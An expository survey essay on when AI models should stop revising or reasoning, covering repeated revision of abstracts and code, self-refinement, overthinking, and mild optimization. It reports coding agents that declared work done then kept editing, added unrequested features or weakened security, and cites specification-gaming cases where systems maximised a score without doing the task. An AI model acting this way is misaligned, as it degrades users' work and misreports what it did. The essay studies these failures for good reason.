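WMT (2026) replaced the error-correction task in its translation-evaluation track with one in which systems must identify translations that people can publish or use without further work. WMT counts a translation as error-free if human raters give it at least 85 points out of 100 and mark no errors in it. The new task separates deciding whether to edit from editing. A post-editor that could make this decision reliably would leave good translations alone and edit only the rest.

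### When a writer wants the fuller rewrite

In the study of essays about money, the heavy users were about as satisfied with their essays as people who wrote alone, even though the essays sounded less like them. This suggests that many people will accept the loss of voice. It is weaker evidence that they prefer a full rewrite, because they did not see a lightly edited version of their own text to compare. With only 27 heavy users, the study could have missed a moderate difference in satisfaction. Abdulhai and colleagues also did not ask readers which essays they preferred.

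Some writers want more than corrections. A job applicant writing in a second language may care more about sounding fluent than about keeping every phrase, and someone who turns rough notes into a press release may have no personal voice to protect. Researchers have separate tests for fluency correction, in which the human reference versions include rewording. When Goto and colleagues ran their voting method on one of these tests, the best rule was to keep any edit that appeared in at least one, two or three of the eight versions, depending on the model. On the mostly clean web text, the best rule was to keep only edits that appeared in all eight. The right amount of restraint for the same model therefore depended on the kind of editing the test was meant to reward.

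"Improve this" doesn't specify the kind of editing the author wants, as "correct the grammar" or "make this sound natural" would. If the rest of the request and the earlier conversation don't make it clear, the assistant can correct the errors, otherwise keep the author's wording, and offer to write a fuller revision as a separate version. The author can then compare the two before giving up any of the original.

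## What happens when a model revises the same text repeatedly

A user can paste a revised draft back and ask the model to improve it again. If the model returns the text unchanged, the text is an exact fixed point of revision for that model and that request. In symbols, *V*ₜ₊₁ = *V*ₜ, where *V*ₜ is the version after *t* rounds. At an approximate fixed point, the model makes only tiny changes, such as adding a hyphen.

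Revising a text until there are no more changes to suggest is closer to maximizing than to satisficing, though a model that has reached this fixed point may look like it is accepting a draft as good enough. The model may also have run out of changes because the text now matches its own style, whether or not the text is good. A model could reword the Millbrook summary until it sounded like the model's other notices, then return it unchanged with "The monitors will cut absences" still in it. A clear notice in an unusual voice might go through several rounds of edits even if it had no faults. A fixed point is therefore not evidence of quality unless someone also compares the versions.

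### Fifty abstracts, ten rounds each

In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts from a leading machine-learning conference ten times each. Every round was a new request containing the paper's title, the latest version of the abstract and the same instructions. They told the model to improve clarity and conciseness, keep every claim and number, avoid swapping synonyms and leave already optimal sentences unchanged. They turned the model's reasoning off.

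They counted a text as having reached an approximate fixed point when two consecutive rounds each had a normalized edit distance below 0.02 and changed the word count by less than 3%. They also compared two temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words, and at 0 it nearly always picks the most likely one.

| Result | Temperature 0 | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts that reached an exact fixed point | 100% | 94% |
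| Average rounds to an exact fixed point | 2.6 | 4.7 |
| Abstracts that reached an approximate fixed point | 100% | 100% |
| Average rounds to an approximate fixed point | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Abstracts unchanged in the last round | 92% | 56% |

Even at temperature 0, the model changed 8% of the abstracts in the last round, although it had returned every one of them unchanged earlier. A fixed point is therefore not always permanent, because the same model can respond differently to the same text.

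The edits shrank quickly. For the default temperature, Wu and colleagues fitted the average edit distance between one version and the next, Δₜ, with the curve

Δₜ ≈ *A*·e^(−*kt*) + *c*,

where *A* = 0.0585, *k* = 0.923 and *c* = 0.0070. Here *c* is a floor, the small amount of change that continues indefinitely, and *k* sets how fast the rest dies away. The part above the floor shrinks by about 60% per round, so the curve falls from 0.066 in the first round to 0.030, 0.016 and 0.011 in the next three. In an abstract of 1,400 characters, the floor would amount to about ten characters of edits per round.

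The curve fits closely, with an *R*² of 0.99, but it has three adjustable parameters and was fitted to only ten averages. Many other curves that drop and level off would probably fit well too. The average edit in the last round was 0.0055, already below the supposed floor.

Based on these results, Wu and colleagues propose stopping the revision once the edits stay below a small threshold for several rounds in a row, perhaps also checking that the length is stable. The rule is easy to apply because it needs no judge or reference text. But it only detects that the model has stopped making larger changes, and it leaves in place any changes from earlier rounds. A 2% threshold would also count a change from "may" to "will" as negligible. If the very first edits fall below the threshold, an assistant could conclude that the draft was finished and return the original.

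The evidence that the abstracts got better is weak. Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared the original, first revision and tenth revision of only ten abstracts. It preferred the tenth every time and gave it full marks for clarity, conciseness and style. The first revisions averaged only 4.2 out of 5 for conciseness, although the revising model changed little after that round. The judge also scored the tenth revision slightly higher on unnecessary change, at 1.6 compared with 1.0 for the original. Model judges have biases, and no human compared the versions.

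A smaller test gives weak evidence that the model was partly moving the abstracts toward its own style. On 15 abstracts from 2020, before ChatGPT, the first edit was larger than on the 2025 abstracts (0.076 compared with 0.059), and the text took 3.0 rounds instead of 2.6 to reach an exact fixed point. This may be because many authors in 2025 had already polished their text with a language model. But 15 abstracts are too few to rule out chance, and writing habits may have changed for other reasons.

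### What a second look adds

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether models can improve their own answers. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (Javaji, Gauri and Zhu, 2025) reports that Self-Refine, a 2023 method in which models criticize and rewrite their own output, raised scores by 5 to 40 percentage points across a range of tasks. Also in 2023, Huang and colleagues found that models could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. Others have since trained models specifically to refine their answers, with good results, but just asking a model "Are you sure?" tends to make it less accurate.

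In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) tested people and models in the same way. Each gave an answer, then saw an earlier answer and could keep or change it. One task was to answer 709 multiple-choice questions about which of four lines of reasoning leads to a given answer in mathematics. Another was to guess the rating, from 1 to 10, that went with each of 908 movie reviews.

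To measure what a revision adds, they ran each model ten times and estimated how likely it was to give the correct answer before and after revising. If those probabilities are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the information gain in bits is

Δ*I* = log₂ *p*₂ − log₂ *p*₁.

A model gains one bit when it goes from five correct runs in ten to ten in ten, and loses one when it falls from eight to four. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that this is just accuracy on a different scale. They use it to compare results on the mathematics questions with those on the movie ratings, where a similar formula uses the size of the errors.

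On the mathematics questions, the gain from revising was close to zero for all five models. For four of them, the difference between revising and answering again from scratch was no larger than chance would explain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly worse, with 80.9% correct after revising and 82.9% from scratch. On the movie ratings, revision made every model less accurate, raising the mean squared error by 5 to 29%. The clearest improvement was on a third task, about the order of events, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 54.8% after revising and 53.0% from scratch.

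These models are old, but GPT-5.2 also dropped from 84.2% to 83.1% on the mathematics questions after a second look. Part of the harm came from the request, which told the models to agree or disagree with "another annotator" even when the answer was their own. With a neutral request to revise only if they found a specific error, models changed far fewer movie ratings, and the loss was smaller but did not disappear.

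Tao and colleagues attribute the results to a lack of outside information. A model's first answer comes from the question and the model itself, so rereading it gives the model no new information about the correct answer. But that can't be the whole explanation, because people who also saw only the question and an earlier answer raised their average accuracy on the mathematics questions from 83% to 88%. More thought can uncover something missed in the question, and these models seem to have made poor use of that opportunity.

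Revision also moved the models' explanations toward what they would have written from scratch. Tao and colleagues averaged the embeddings of each model's fresh answers to a question and found that revision brought explanations closer to that average for all five models, while people's revisions moved slightly away from it. This is more direct evidence than the abstracts provide that models revise toward their own habits, though it comes from short explanations rather than drafts.

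When GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1 saw two separate first answers from the same model, the first revision sometimes brought a larger gain, but the results varied widely and later rounds added almost nothing. An answer from another model helped only if that model was stronger. A vote among the five models' first answers got 85.1% of the mathematics questions right, which was better than four of the models alone but worse than DeepSeek-R1, at 94.8%.

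Outside feedback helped more than unaided revision in one experiment, where the models were told only whether their first answer was right or wrong. GPT-4o scored 86.5% with this feedback and 79.1% without it. Much of the benefit came from leaving correct answers alone, which the models did at least 97% of the time. They were much worse at fixing wrong answers. Guessing among the three remaining options would fix a third of them, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet (37.2%) and DeepSeek-R1 (41.3%) clearly did better. Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 fixed about 17%.

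A draft rarely comes with such a signal, but the author can often supply the missing fact, as the school could about absences.

Revision without outside information can sometimes help. Javaji and colleagues gave four models competition-level mathematics problems and asked for eleven revisions of each solution. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, started with about 7% correct. It ended at roughly 34% when told only to improve the solution and 82% when told to elaborate on each step. These gains are surprisingly large for such a weak model, and a Gemini model did the grading, so the results need confirmation. If they hold up, they suggest that asking for more detailed work can help much more than asking for something "better".

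### Code that settles and code that does not

In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) had GPT-5.1 refactor (reorganize without changing what the code does) 230 short Java programs five times each. The programs came from a teaching collection that follows good practice, and the request was "Refactor this code for improved readability." As with the abstracts, each round was a new request, at temperature 0.

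The model made most of its changes early, leaving 45% of the lines unchanged in the first round, 76% in the second and 92% in the fifth. Across the rounds, the average program grew from 58 lines of code to more than 73, the number of methods (named blocks of code) roughly doubled, and the model removed many comments. The share of passing tests fell by less than one percentage point per round, usually because a change broke an unusual case such as empty input.

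Peitek and colleagues also started from two damaged copies of each program, one with meaningless names and one without comments. After five rounds of revision, the original and both copies had about the same number of methods and lines of code. This suggests that the model has a preferred layout and moves code toward it from different starting points. The wording of the code did not fully converge, though. The original and the copy without comments were nearly identical at first, but revision made them less alike. Their score on a measure of how similar the differing lines were fell from 0.98 to about 0.87.

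Coding agents that remember the conversation behave less steadily. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code with five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 50 small, clean Java programs and ten highly graded student projects. A simulated developer asked for more refactoring ten times in a row without saying what to change or why.

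The agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 turns, about 15%. In 83% of the turns where they stopped, they explicitly declined to make changes, and in 61% they asked for a concrete goal. Before first stopping, they added, deleted and edited up to 31 times as many lines as the original program contained. Many also said that the work was done but started editing again when the user repeated the request.

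Most of the measurable improvement came in the first turn, when complexity and other warning signs fell sharply. After that, those measures hardly changed, while the parts of the programs became more dependent on one another. The early gains suggest that some of the code wasn't finished to begin with, so the first edit is easier to justify than the next nine. Jiang and colleagues describe their simulated developer as a deliberately demanding user, so the results show how agents behave under pressure rather than in a typical session.

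The growth can be worse when each round brings new requirements. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), agents extended their own programs step by step. The share of redundant or duplicated code rose in 75.5% of the runs. Complexity became more concentrated in a few large functions in 77% of the runs, compared with 53% of 473 human projects. Agents told to avoid bloated code started with cleaner programs, but the instructions did not slow the decline. Some growth is natural when a program has to do more. The comparison with human projects is rough because a step in this benchmark may be larger than a typical human update.

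Repeated revision can also make code less secure. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) asked GPT-4o to revise ten programs over ten rounds, starting from versions that had passed security reviews. Programs averaged 2.1 security faults in the first rounds and 6.2 in the last three. With vague requests such as "Make this code better", one database function lost its protection against malicious input in the second round, and the model then built more insecure features on top of it. The model introduced the fewest faults when asked to improve security, but it still introduced some. The experiment used one older model and no human review between rounds, so it is better evidence of the danger of unattended revision than of how often current models cause such faults.

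Pass rates can also collapse, though the most dramatic example is partly due to the experiment's design. Javaji and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 solved up to 90% of a set of coding problems at first but close to none by the fourth turn. After the first turn, the model saw only its previous code, not the original problem, so it could easily remove something the tests required.

### Why code may keep changing where abstracts settle

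The request probably matters more than whether the text is code or prose. The instructions for the abstracts ruled out new information and favored short text, which left the model few acceptable changes after the first rounds. A request for "better" code has no such limits, so the model can always add another check, class or feature, and each addition gives the next round something else to improve.

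The strongest evidence for this comes from Peitek and colleagues, who varied the request but kept the model and programs the same. When they asked for readability with special attention to names, the model kept renaming things in about a fifth of the lines, even in late rounds. When they asked for special attention to comments instead, the well-written programs soon settled. Several names for a variable may be equally good, so a model told to find a better one can switch between them indefinitely.

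Prose can also keep changing when the request is open-ended. When Javaji and colleagues repeatedly asked Llama 3.1 8B to make a scientific idea more novel, its final answer was over 16 times as long as its first, but less than a tenth of the phrases in it were new.

Memory of the conversation may be another cause. In the studies where the text settled, the model had no record of having revised it before. The agents in Jiang and colleagues' study could see every earlier request, and being asked again may have suggested that the user was still unhappy. With GPT-5.5 on one small program, higher reasoning effort did not help the agent stop and led it to delete and rebuild more of its own additions. But the studies also used different models, tools and requests, and none ran the same task with and without the history, so they don't show whether memory made the difference.

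Stopping early also has a drawback, because a later revision may be much better. In the blog post *write better code* (2025), a programmer gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a small number puzzle and then typed "write better code" four times. The first revision was 2.7 times as fast as the original program, the second was 5.1 times as fast after the programmer had fixed some errors, and the third was only 4.1 times as fast. The fourth was about 100 times as fast, though it also included logging and other "enterprise" features that nobody had asked for.

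A clearer request produced much of that gain without any revision. When the programmer started again, specified what kind of speed improvements to make, and told the model to add nothing unnecessary, the first answer was 59 times as fast as the original program. The programmer then asked for more optimization, and the next version was slower and calculated the digit sums incorrectly.

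## When longer reasoning makes the answer worse

A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers can revise its work several times within one reply. It may reach the right answer early and then keep checking it. Reasoning that continues after it has stopped helping is called overthinking. It wastes the user's time and money if the answer stays right, and does harm if the model changes the answer to a wrong one.

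An assistant could also overthink a finished draft, first judging that it is ready and then reasoning further and deciding to edit it. But researchers have mostly studied overthinking on questions with one correct answer, where they can tell exactly when the model reached it.

### Wasteful and harmful overthinking

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, looked for the earliest point at which a model could give the right answer. They let the model finish its reasoning and split the text into steps at the line breaks. Then they cut the reasoning off after each step, added "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem", and made the model answer from there. They also tested it with no reasoning.

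Any reasoning after the first right answer counts as overthinking. The extra steps are wasteful if the final answer is still right and harmful if it is wrong. The harmful rate is the share of all questions on which a model reaches the right answer but ends with a wrong one. In one case, a model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared from a food web. It later changed its answer to herring, even though its own explanation had herring increasing.

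The table shows the results for two models on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students.

| Model and test | Accuracy with full reasoning | Accuracy if stopped at the first right answer | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3, AIME | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
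| InternS1, AIME | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

Much of the reasoning was also unnecessary. Qwen3 wrote an average of 372.5 steps per AIME problem, but would have needed only 29.9 if it had stopped at the first right answer. Five models that reason about images had lower harmful rates on easy material, such as 3.9% to 7.8% on questions about diagrams. When these models abandoned a right answer, they had usually misread the picture or drawn an unsupported conclusion. Calculation errors were never the most common cause.

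The harmful rates probably overstate the problem. A model that wavers among a few options for more than a hundred steps will probably land on the right one by luck at some point, and the method then counts it as having had the answer. Caldarella and colleagues point out that harmful overthinking was more common on free-form questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), although lucky guesses should be rarer there. So luck can't be the whole explanation. But a model may still pass through the right answer while trying several candidates, without any good reason to stop there.

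### Answers that flip as the budget grows

Researchers can also limit how much a model reasons and see how its answers change as they raise the limit, which they measure in tokens (words and parts of words). In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) gave two open models limits of 500 to 16,000 tokens. If a model was about to stop early, they added "Wait" to keep it reasoning, and when it reached the limit, they made it answer. They recorded a flip whenever an answer changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, from one limit to the next.

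On 60 AIME problems, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-32B rose from 28.2% with 500 tokens to 46.5% with 4,000 and 55.8% with 12,000, then fell to 54.9% with 16,000. On MATH-500, whose problems are graded from 1 to 5 by difficulty, the best token budget was about 1,000 for the easiest level and 7,500 for the hardest.

Zhou and colleagues read 80 of the cases in which the answer changed from right to wrong. In 54 of them, the model explicitly reconsidered a right answer and rejected it. In one problem, for example, it correctly counted 220 arrangements, then decided it might have overcounted and changed the answer to 198. In another 16 cases it tried a second valid method and made a mistake, and in the other 10 its reasoning became repetitive and unfocused.

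They also report that harmful flips outnumber helpful ones beyond about 7,000 tokens on AIME, and on MATH-500 beyond 2,000 tokens for easy problems and 8,000 for the hardest. But the AIME flip counts don't fit the accuracy figures. Each helpful flip adds a right answer and each harmful one removes one, so the net number of flips must equal the change in right answers. From 12,000 tokens on, they list 24 helpful flips and 79 harmful ones, a net loss of 55 right answers on a set of 60 problems. Yet accuracy fell by only 0.9 points over that range, or about half a problem. The examples show that models do abandon right answers, but the exact crossover points are doubtful.

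If tokens have a price, it makes sense to stop well before accuracy peaks. Zhou and colleagues score a budget of *t* tokens as

*U*(*t*) = Acc(*t*) − *λ*·*t*/16,000,

where Acc(*t*) is the accuracy and *λ* sets how much the cost matters. With *λ* = 0.5, another 500 tokens cost about 1.6 points of accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-32B gained about 2.2 points per 500 tokens between 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, but only 0.9 between 4,000 and 6,000. It should therefore stop at around 4,000, somewhat earlier than the 6,000 that Zhou and colleagues suggest. Ferguson's house seller follows the same logic.

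### Accuracy along a single line of reasoning

A single answer at each cut in the reasoning may be right or wrong by chance, so Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 16 at each cut in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*. They tested six open models on 963 questions in mathematics, science and programming, with 16 separate lines of reasoning, or traces, per question.

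Let *P*(*k*) be the share of right answers after step *k*, *L*(*k*) the number of reasoning tokens up to that step, and *n* the last step. Let *k*\* be the earliest step at which *P* reaches its highest value. The two measures are

overthinking ratio = 1 − *L*(*k*\*)/*L*(*n*) and

accuracy degradation = *P*(*k*\*) − *P*(*n*).

Suppose a reasoning trace is 8,000 tokens long. Its accuracy peaks after 2,000 tokens, when 14 of the 16 answers are right, and falls to 12 of 16 by the end. Its overthinking ratio is 75%, because 6,000 of the 8,000 tokens come after the peak, and its accuracy degradation is 2/16, or 12.5 percentage points.

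Averaged over all the tests, the six models' overthinking ratios (the share of tokens that came after the best point) ranged from 41.1% to 74.4%, and their accuracy fell by 5.64 to 13.40 points. A higher ratio did not always mean a larger loss. On MATH-500, 78.8% of the tokens came after the best point, but accuracy fell by only 1.83 points. On GPQA, the ratio was 61.4% and accuracy fell by 16.98 points. Most late steps left the accuracy unchanged.

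Guan and colleagues pick the best stopping point after seeing all the results, so the degradation can never be negative. Chance also makes some stopping points look better than they are, which inflates the degradation. When they used only 4 of the 16 answers at each stopping point, the average degradation rose from 9.03 to 11.07 points, so with more than 16 answers it would probably fall below 9.03. The 9-point loss is relative to a stopping point that nobody could have chosen in advance.

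*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) challenges the evidence for harmful overthinking more directly. It reports that the falling accuracy curves in earlier work largely reflect which traces are still running at each length. Suppose the traces for 60 easy problems finish early with 90% right, while those for 40 hard problems continue with 40% right. Accuracy is 70% over all the traces and 40% over those still running, although no answer has changed.

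The fairer comparison is between the answer a trace would give now and the answer it gives after continuing. By this measure, continuing rarely lost a correct answer, and the losses were concentrated in a few problems. The experiments covered only mathematics and models of up to 8 billion parameters. Caldarella and colleagues found that the chance a model's answer was still right fell to about 20% roughly 100 steps after it first had the right answer. The same effect could explain part of that drop, because traces that run on for another 100 steps probably involve harder questions.

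### Why accurate models have more to lose

Even a small risk of spoiling right answers can outweigh the benefit of further reasoning if most answers are right to begin with. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. Further reasoning then corrects 2 of the 20 wrong answers but spoils 6 of the 80 right ones, so the score falls from 80 to 76. This happens even though the reasoning is more likely to correct a wrong answer (10%) than to spoil a right one (7.5%), because there are four times as many right answers as wrong ones.

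In general, if a share *a* of the answers is right, and the extra steps correct a share *f* of the wrong answers and spoil a share *s* of the right ones, accuracy changes by

(1 − *a*)·*f* − *a*·*s*.

The extra steps help only if *a* is below *f*/(*f* + *s*), which here is 0.10/0.175, or about 57%. The table keeps the same two rates and varies the starting point.

| Right answers out of 100 at the start | Corrected | Spoiled | Change |
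|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6.0 | 3.0 | +3.0 |
| 57 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 0 |
| 80 | 2.0 | 6.0 | −4.0 |
| 95 | 0.5 | 7.1 | −6.6 |

In practice, the rates would not stay the same, because a model is less likely to change its answer on questions it nearly always gets right. The models Guan and colleagues tested averaged 94.6% on MATH-500 and fell less than 2 points from their peak, a far smaller drop than the last row of the table would suggest.

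The same calculation applies when an assistant takes a second look at a set of drafts. If most of them are finished, the harm from finding imaginary faults in a few good drafts can outweigh the benefit of catching real faults in the bad ones.

### Hard problems and newer models

Long reasoning is still generally useful. In the tests by Guan and colleagues, the six models averaged 36% with no reasoning and 72% with full reasoning. On AIME problems, the figures were 13% and 67%. Limiting DeepSeek-R1-32B to 2,000 tokens to prevent overthinking would have lowered its AIME score from 55.8% to 37.8%.

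More effort also helps some recent models. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about computer chips for running language models, cites figures from two developers. Raising the effort setting of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 lifted its average on eight reasoning tests from 67.1% to 76.3% and used about 2.5 times as many output tokens. Raising GLM-5.3's effort from high to the maximum improved its score on a coding benchmark from 31.4% to 34.5% and increased its token use from about 50,000 to 75,000 per task. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both use their maximum effort by default, so someone who asks either to check a short email may get far more reasoning than the task needs.

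In other tests of recent models, extra effort sometimes didn't help. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) ran Kimi K3 on four benchmarks with reasoning off and at three levels of effort, and more reasoning did not always raise the success rate. *TuringSpace* (2026) ran four leading models at every effort level on 125 interactive puzzles, and higher effort helped only some of them. At medium effort, the models that reasoned longest tended to solve the fewest puzzles. Weaker models may need more steps, so this doesn't show that the reasoning hurt them. The stronger models also saved more of their reasoning for hard puzzles, while the weaker ones reasoned almost as long on easy ones.

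*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a case where extra effort was wasted but did no harm. Claude Opus 5 got full marks on two programming tasks at all five effort levels, but on one of them the highest level cost 2.3 times as much as the lowest. Since the lowest level already got full marks, more effort couldn't raise the score. It could have lowered the score but didn't, though two tasks are a very small sample.

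These comparisons use separate runs at different effort settings, so they can't show whether a model reached the right answer and then abandoned it. Testing that would require cutting off the reasoning at many points, as Caldarella and Guan did with older open models, but the full reasoning of most leading models isn't available. In the study of wasteful agents, it was available only for Kimi K3. The newest models clearly still waste effort on some tasks, but how often they abandon a right answer after more reasoning is unknown.

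### Ways to stop in time

Developers can set a model's reasoning length in advance or stop the model partway through. Guan and colleagues calculated the best result each of three strategies could achieve if every decision were made with hindsight. The last column shows the share of the full token budget each strategy would need to match the accuracy of full reasoning.

| Strategy | What it decides | Best possible accuracy | Budget needed to match full reasoning |
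|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | Nothing | 72% | 100% |
| Routing | Whether to reason at all, for each question | 73% | 71% |
| Adaptive budget | A token limit for each question | 76% | 35% |
| Early exit | When to stop, for each trace | 81% | 14% |

Early exit has the highest ceiling because two traces for the same question can reach their best points at very different times. But its 81% ceiling is the accuracy of full reasoning plus the average degradation of 9 points, so chance inflates it in the same way. Guan and colleagues also adapted one published method of each kind, and all three fell short of their ceilings.

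Early exit is difficult because the model can't identify when its answer is correct. A simple method is to stop once the answer has stayed the same for several steps. When Caldarella and colleagues stopped their image models after five unchanged steps, average reasoning length fell from 17.2 to 8.9 steps and accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%. The harmful rate rose from 10.1% to 18.4%, and with a limit of two unchanged steps it was 14.1%. They conclude that shorter reasoning does not cure harmful overthinking.

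The 8-point rise must partly reflect some difference between the runs other than the shortened traces. Cutting a trace short can't add right answers to it, so on the same traces the harmful rate could rise by no more than accuracy fell, about 2 points. Still, the loss of accuracy shows the method's basic weakness, which is that a model can settle on a wrong answer as steadily as on a right one.

Warning signs in the reasoning may work better. Zhou and colleagues combined three of them: hesitant words such as "wait" and "actually", repeated changes of answer, and changes in the model's confidence. Stopping on these signs kept 97% of the peak accuracy with 60% of the tokens. But hesitation can also help. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Model Scaling* that prolonging the reasoning with words like "wait" improved accuracy before the model had reached a correct answer and reduced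 it afterward.

Wang and colleagues therefore had a second model, Qwen2.5-72B, evaluate the reasoning each time the first model wrote such a word. It checked whether the reasoning was sound and had reached a final answer, then returned advice to stop, continue or correct course. They also trained the first model to respond to this advice, using rewards based on correctness, format and length. On AIME problems with a limit of 8,000 tokens, the system was 7.19% more accurate than the reasoning model QwQ-32B and used 81% fewer tokens. The limit probably favored the system, since a model that reasons at length may run out of tokens before it answers. Some of the gain may also have come from the larger model's help.

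Training a model to reason briefly can reduce wasted steps without an outside judge. DualMind-VLM, an image model trained to choose between answering quickly and reasoning slowly, used an average of 11.2 steps, against 23.4 for VL-Rethinker, a model trained to reflect more. Their accuracy was almost the same (66.3% and 66.6%), and DualMind-VLM had a slightly lower harmful rate (8.6% against 11.1%). The models differ in other ways, so training may not fully explain these differences. Rewarding short reasoning could also teach a model to give up too early on hard problems. To avoid this, Caldarella and colleagues suggest rewarding a model for reasoning long enough to find the right answer and no longer.

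### Does more reasoning lead to needless edits?

Two experiments have tested this directly, and neither shows that high reasoning effort causes needless edits.

Gloaguen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 mini at four effort levels on FixedBench, where the reported bug is already fixed and the right response is to leave the code alone. The model left it alone in 61.5% of cases at low effort, 63.3% at medium, 64.3% at high and 65.8% at extra high. If anything, it made slightly fewer needless edits when it reasoned more.

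The trend was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.083), but the test could not have produced a *p*-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. It uses only the order of the four rates, and four values fall in a perfect rising or falling order by chance in 2 of 24 arrangements, so the lowest possible *p* is 0.083. Each rate also has a margin of error of about 7 points. In the main experiment, the same model at the same top setting left the code alone in 60.5% of cases, so two runs can differ by more than the whole effect of effort. A small benefit or harm is therefore still possible. Either would matter much less than the wording of the request, since telling the model that making no changes was an option raised correct abstention by 28 points.

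The second experiment, by Zhu and colleagues, used small functions with planted bugs and measured how much more code each repair changed than the smallest known repair. The table compares the mean of this excess edit distance for six models with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and at its highest.

| Model | Plain request, no reasoning | Plain request, high reasoning | With preservation instruction, no reasoning | With preservation instruction, high reasoning |
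|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.070 | 0.075 | 0.056 | 0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.101 | 0.094 | 0.066 | 0.059 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.115 | 0.097 | 0.065 | 0.048 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.275 | 0.265 | 0.210 | 0.218 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.299 | 0.299 | 0.157 | 0.159 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.327 | 0.395 | 0.285 | 0.226 |

Reasoning made the edits of Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly smaller with both requests. It made GPT-5.4's edits larger with the plain request and smaller with the preservation instruction. For the other three models, the differences were tiny. The effect on added complexity was just as mixed. With the plain request, reasoning lowered it from 1.22 to 0.92 for DeepSeek V3.2 but raised it from 0.79 to 1.02 for GPT-5.5. The table covers only repairs that passed the tests, so a model's results with and without reasoning may not cover exactly the same functions.

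On larger programs, Goel and colleagues found no significant link between a task's difficulty and the share of unneeded code in an agent's patch. This is weak evidence about reasoning, because they did not compare effort levels. The closest thing to evidence of harm is that GPT-5.5, when repeatedly asked to refactor one small program, reworked it more at higher effort.

Overthinking may still cause some needless edits that these experiments would miss. The experiments compare averages, so edits that extra reasoning causes could be offset by edits that it prevents. A better test would interrupt an agent's reasoning at several points and ask each time whether the code needs a change. If agents often began with "no" and ended with "yes" on code that was already correct, they would be overthinking in the harmful sense. The test would also need broken code, because an agent that stops at its first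 "no" could easily accept a repair that only looks finished.

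## Satisficing agents, quantilizers and other limits on optimization

An assistant that keeps reasoning about or rewriting a finished draft is searching for something better than what it already has. AI safety theorists have asked how to build an agent that doesn't search so hard. They use the term mild optimization for pursuing a goal well enough without pushing its score to the extreme. *Mild optimization*, a wiki page for researchers in the field, gives the example of an agent told to paint one car pink. The agent should paint the car and stop, without trying to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score or painting every other car it can reach.

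Most of this theory concerns agents far more powerful than a writing assistant. But some results apply to any system that picks the highest-scoring option, including a language model that writes ten versions of a school notice and returns the one a rating model scores highest.

### Why a higher score can mean a worse text

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, lists several systems that scored well without doing what their designers wanted. A program trained to play a boat-racing game went in a small circle, hitting the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race. Simulated creatures rewarded for speed grew large legs and fell over.

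Goodhart's law is the general observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what people want once someone optimizes for it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes four forms of the law, which tend to appear one after another as optimization gets stronger. All four can affect edits to a draft:

- Regressional: a rating is partly luck, so the highest-rated of many versions is usually overrated.
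- Causal: good reports often have a summary on the first page, but adding one to a bad report doesn't make it good.
- Extremal: cutting words makes most notices clearer, but a notice cut to five words leaves out what parents need.
- Adversarial: a model trained against an automatic judge may learn phrases that win high marks from that judge whatever the text is worth.

Random errors in the judge's scores exaggerate how good the chosen version is, but a longer search still usually finds better texts. Suppose the quality of the versions and the judge's errors are independent, follow bell curves and vary by the same amount. A version that scores 10 points above average is then about 5 points better than average. Quality falls with a longer search only if the very highest scores come mostly from something other than quality.

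Suppose that a judge's scores for a model's revisions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A revision's true value equals its score, except that the top 5% of revisions are worthless because each contains an impressive false claim. If the model writes *n* revisions and returns the one with the highest score, its average score is *n*/(*n* + 1) and its average true value is 0.95ⁿ⁺¹ · *n*/(*n* + 1).

| Revisions written | Average score | Average true value |
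|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

Choosing the highest-scoring of four revisions gives the best result. With 50 revisions, the highest-scoring one is worthless 92% of the time, even though the judge scores 95% of all revisions exactly right.

### Bounded goals and unstable satisficers

Giving an agent a goal it can fully achieve may not stop it from optimizing, because it can never be certain that it has succeeded. Suppose its score is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. If the first car is pink, painting a second adds nothing to the score. But *Mild optimization* points out that a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success still ranks above one with a 0.999 chance, so the agent could keep using paint, energy and equipment to raise the probability. Similarly, an assistant whose only goal is an error-free notice could always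 justify one more check.

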